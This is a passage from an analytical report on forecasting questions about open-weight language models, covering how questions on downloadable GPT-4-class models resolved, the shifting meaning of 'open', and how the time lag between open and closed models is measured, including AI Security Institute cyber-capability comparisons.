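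The amount of computing required does not alone explain this. Artetxe and colleagues' figure for GPT-3, scaled up, implies that training a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used twice that many operations for Grok 4 in 2025. Developers preferred to train smaller models on more text. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

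### Capability: a downloadable GPT-4

Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) was about a model as capable as the "original GPT-4" and had a deadline of 1 January 2025. Its title required the model to be "widely available for download" but did not mention open source, which avoided the kind of licence dispute that BLOOM raised.

The word "original" mattered because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rates the March 2023 version at 126 and the June 2023 version at 122, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. A model scoring 124 would match the June version but fall short of the March version.

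The question resolved Yes on 23 July 2024, with a last forecast of 99%. Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B almost certainly led to this resolution. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates the model to July 2024, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 71 days behind the best closed models at release. Seventy-one days before 23 July was 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o.

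Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* had a 2027 deadline but resolved Yes by the end of 2024. Its last forecast was also 99%. Llama 3.1 may have settled this question too. If so, Metaculus used "open-source" loosely, because Lambert calls Llama open-weight and reserves "open source" for models released with their training data and code.

One definition of "as capable" survives in Manifold's *When will an open-source LLM be released*, which was about models better than GPT-4. An open model had to match or beat GPT-4 on at least three benchmarks that were reasonably standard at the time and fairly general. Its code and weights also had to be openly available, "regardless of the license". The definition leaves the choice of benchmarks to whoever resolves the question, and a model could meet the standard on three benchmarks while trailing GPT-4 on many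 others.

The rules of another Manifold question, on whether an open-source model would beat GPT-4, required the model to be "verifiably open source". Users argued over whether Llama 3.1 qualified. One thought it failed because its codebase was not freely available. Another replied that Meta had published the training code, and that if the training data had to be public too, the answer would always be No, because copyright prevents companies from publishing it.

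### Frontier status

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covers the start of 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. Metaculus resolved 2024 as No and 2025 as Yes, and annulled 2026, so forecasts for that year earned no score. An earlier copy of the page (Metaculus) shows 15% for 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. These appear to be community forecasts. If so, forecasters had thought a Yes for 2025 unlikely.

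DeepSeek-V3 is a plausible reason for the Yes resolution. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024, six days before the question's date. It scores 133 on Epoch's index, compared with 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The timing also fits *How far behind are open models?*, which compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that the gap was smallest around January 2025.

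The archived page gives the resolution date as 21 October 2025, ten weeks before 1 January 2026. If that date applies to the 2026 part, Metaculus annulled it before anyone could know the answer. In that case, the reason was more likely a problem with the criteria than a close result. "Frontier" may have depended on a ranking or a threshold that no longer worked, but this is a guess.

A 2026 question analysed by the forecasting company FutureSearch defined leadership precisely. An open-weight model had to hold first place on a leaderboard for a total of 91 days, with tied days counting as half. The median lead on that leaderboard had lasted about seven weeks, so a typical leader would fall well short.

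### Explicit terms: an open model from OpenAI

Manifold's *OpenAI releases open-source model exceeding 8B parameters by EOY2026?* has terms that deal with most of the ambiguities in isinlor's title.

| Term in the Manifold question | Ambiguity in the 2020 title | Effect on the candidates of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters of all experts count | Whether a sparse model's total size is what matters | Meta's and Google's sparse models are large enough |
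| Access needs no manual verification or screening | Whether gated access counts as open | OPT-175B fails |
| The developer need not publish training code or data | How much the developer must release | YaLM-100B passes without its training code |
| The model must be "genuinely open-source" | Whether a use-restricted licence qualifies | BLOOM remains in dispute |

These terms would not have given isinlor's question an undisputed date, because they include the sparse models whose release dates are uncertain. The Manifold question also does not mention commercial use.

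OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and Epoch AI classifies its weights as open and unrestricted. The model has about fifteen times the required number of parameters and appears to meet every term. The question should therefore resolve Yes if it opened before that release. Traders put the chance of Yes at 95% in the archived copy.

None of the terms requires the model to be any good, but Manifold's *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025) counts only models that are "pretty good". Otherwise, someone could win by uploading 100 trillion random numbers. The requirement excludes such an upload but gives no way to decide whether a mediocre model counts.

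### Bias and accuracy in Metaculus's AI forecasts

The median forecast on the 2020 question was too early. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined whether Metaculus forecasters generally expected AI progress too soon. The funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned 111 questions, of which 69 had clear results by June 2023. For each of these, Prieto calculated how much probability the final forecast had placed below the true value. If forecasts are unbiased, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all the questions, any unevenness was small enough to be due to chance.

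However, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their overestimates tended to be large, with the true value more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

Forecast accuracy was poor. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's resolved questions of this kind. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores 0, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than that. Prieto found no sign that scores were worse when more time passed between a question's close and its resolution.

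A single release 197 days after the median is consistent with these results, but it would also be consistent with many others. Nobody can apply Prieto's test to it without the missing forecast curve. The direction of the error matches the overestimates of computing power, and a shortage of computing power did delay EleutherAI. But the tournament's computing questions concerned chip prices and supercomputer rankings, and none of its categories covered developers' decisions to release weights.

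### Cottier's predictions about openness

In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language-model developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would be more closed on average in every following year than in 2022. Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would openly publish fewer of its best models.

Both predictions look right so far. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 are available only through an API. Google had already withheld the weights of PaLM, its largest model of 2022. Developers now also disclose less about training. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training details in 2020, whereas Epoch has no figure for the computation used to train any of the three newer models.

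The leading companies do release the weights of weaker models. Google DeepMind released Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. According to FutureSearch, OpenAI deliberately positioned gpt-oss-120b far below the frontier. It scores 141 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without its weights, scores 150.

Cottier also gave a 70% chance that, over the next five years, at least one developer would both match the best models within a year and want to spread the capability. This has held for four years. Cottier named Meta as a candidate, and its release of Llama 3.1 in 2024 supported this, but Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have since released many of the strongest open models. Meta offered its Muse Spark model only through an API in April 2026, though Lambert listed Muse among the open-weight families that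 October.

Cottier thought this source of open models was more than 50% likely to shrink after those five years, either because the leaders would be too far ahead to copy or because even willing developers would judge release too dangerous. Z.ai gave an early sign of the second reason in August 2026, when it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying a release for safety reasons.

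The delay lasted at most two months, since Epoch AI listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October. Later that month, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Why a time lag is more informative than size

Parameter counts have become a poor guide to what a model can do. Epoch AI inferred the sizes of closed models from their prices and speeds, and estimated that frontier models shrank after GPT-4, probably by close to a factor of ten, to around 400 billion parameters or fewer. Some open models released since then are much larger. The investor Tunguz puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. Yet gpt-oss-120b, which is smaller than GPT-3, scores well above the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index. All of these open models would meet isinlor's threshold, despite their differences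 in size and capability.

Training computation is a better measure of size because sparsity does not inflate it as easily. The Metaculus question *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* uses this measure, with GPT-4 as the baseline for publicly downloadable models. But developers also learn to get better performance from the same computation. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with less than a sixth of GPT-4's computation and scored higher.

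Raschka compares open-weight models with closed ones by time lag, taking an open-weight model's benchmark score and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

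*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the lag between the best closed models and open ones as preparation time. Defenders with access to the closed models can use that period to repair their systems before attackers get similar capabilities without safeguards. They can estimate how long they have from the size of the lag, but not from an open model's parameter count.

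### What a lag leaves to judgement

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the tests used. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on cybersecurity alone and found a lag about twice as long as Raschka's general one. Within cybersecurity, the lag also varies with the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

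Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Tests also go out of date, which makes it harder to compare models over long periods. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history of open models into eras, and it judged Llama 2 on four benchmarks from its era.

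The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 when it counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

The measured lag also depends on the starting date. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, because it matched a score that closed models first reached in May 2024. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so if Metaculus's resolution is right, people who wanted a downloadable model as good as GPT-4 had waited 497 days. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how close the new model was to the frontier, and the second measures how long users went without an equivalent.

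The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The release date can also be unclear when a model is announced before its weights are published. Tunguz dates Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026, but according to AISI, Moonshot had promised the weights only for the end of that month.

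All these estimates leave out unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the best existing models may be longer. "Open" in these estimates also means that people can download the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Measuring the lag under that definition would require other models, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

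Some forecasters now predict how long open models will take to catch up with closed ones. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* puts the expected lag at 9.3 months for 2027, and its 2030 version puts it at 14 months. Only a handful of people had traded on either, so these figures are weak evidence. Dborin's *Prediction* used the history of the lag to forecast that a frontier open-source model would arrive on 3 December 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the index that Raschka used.
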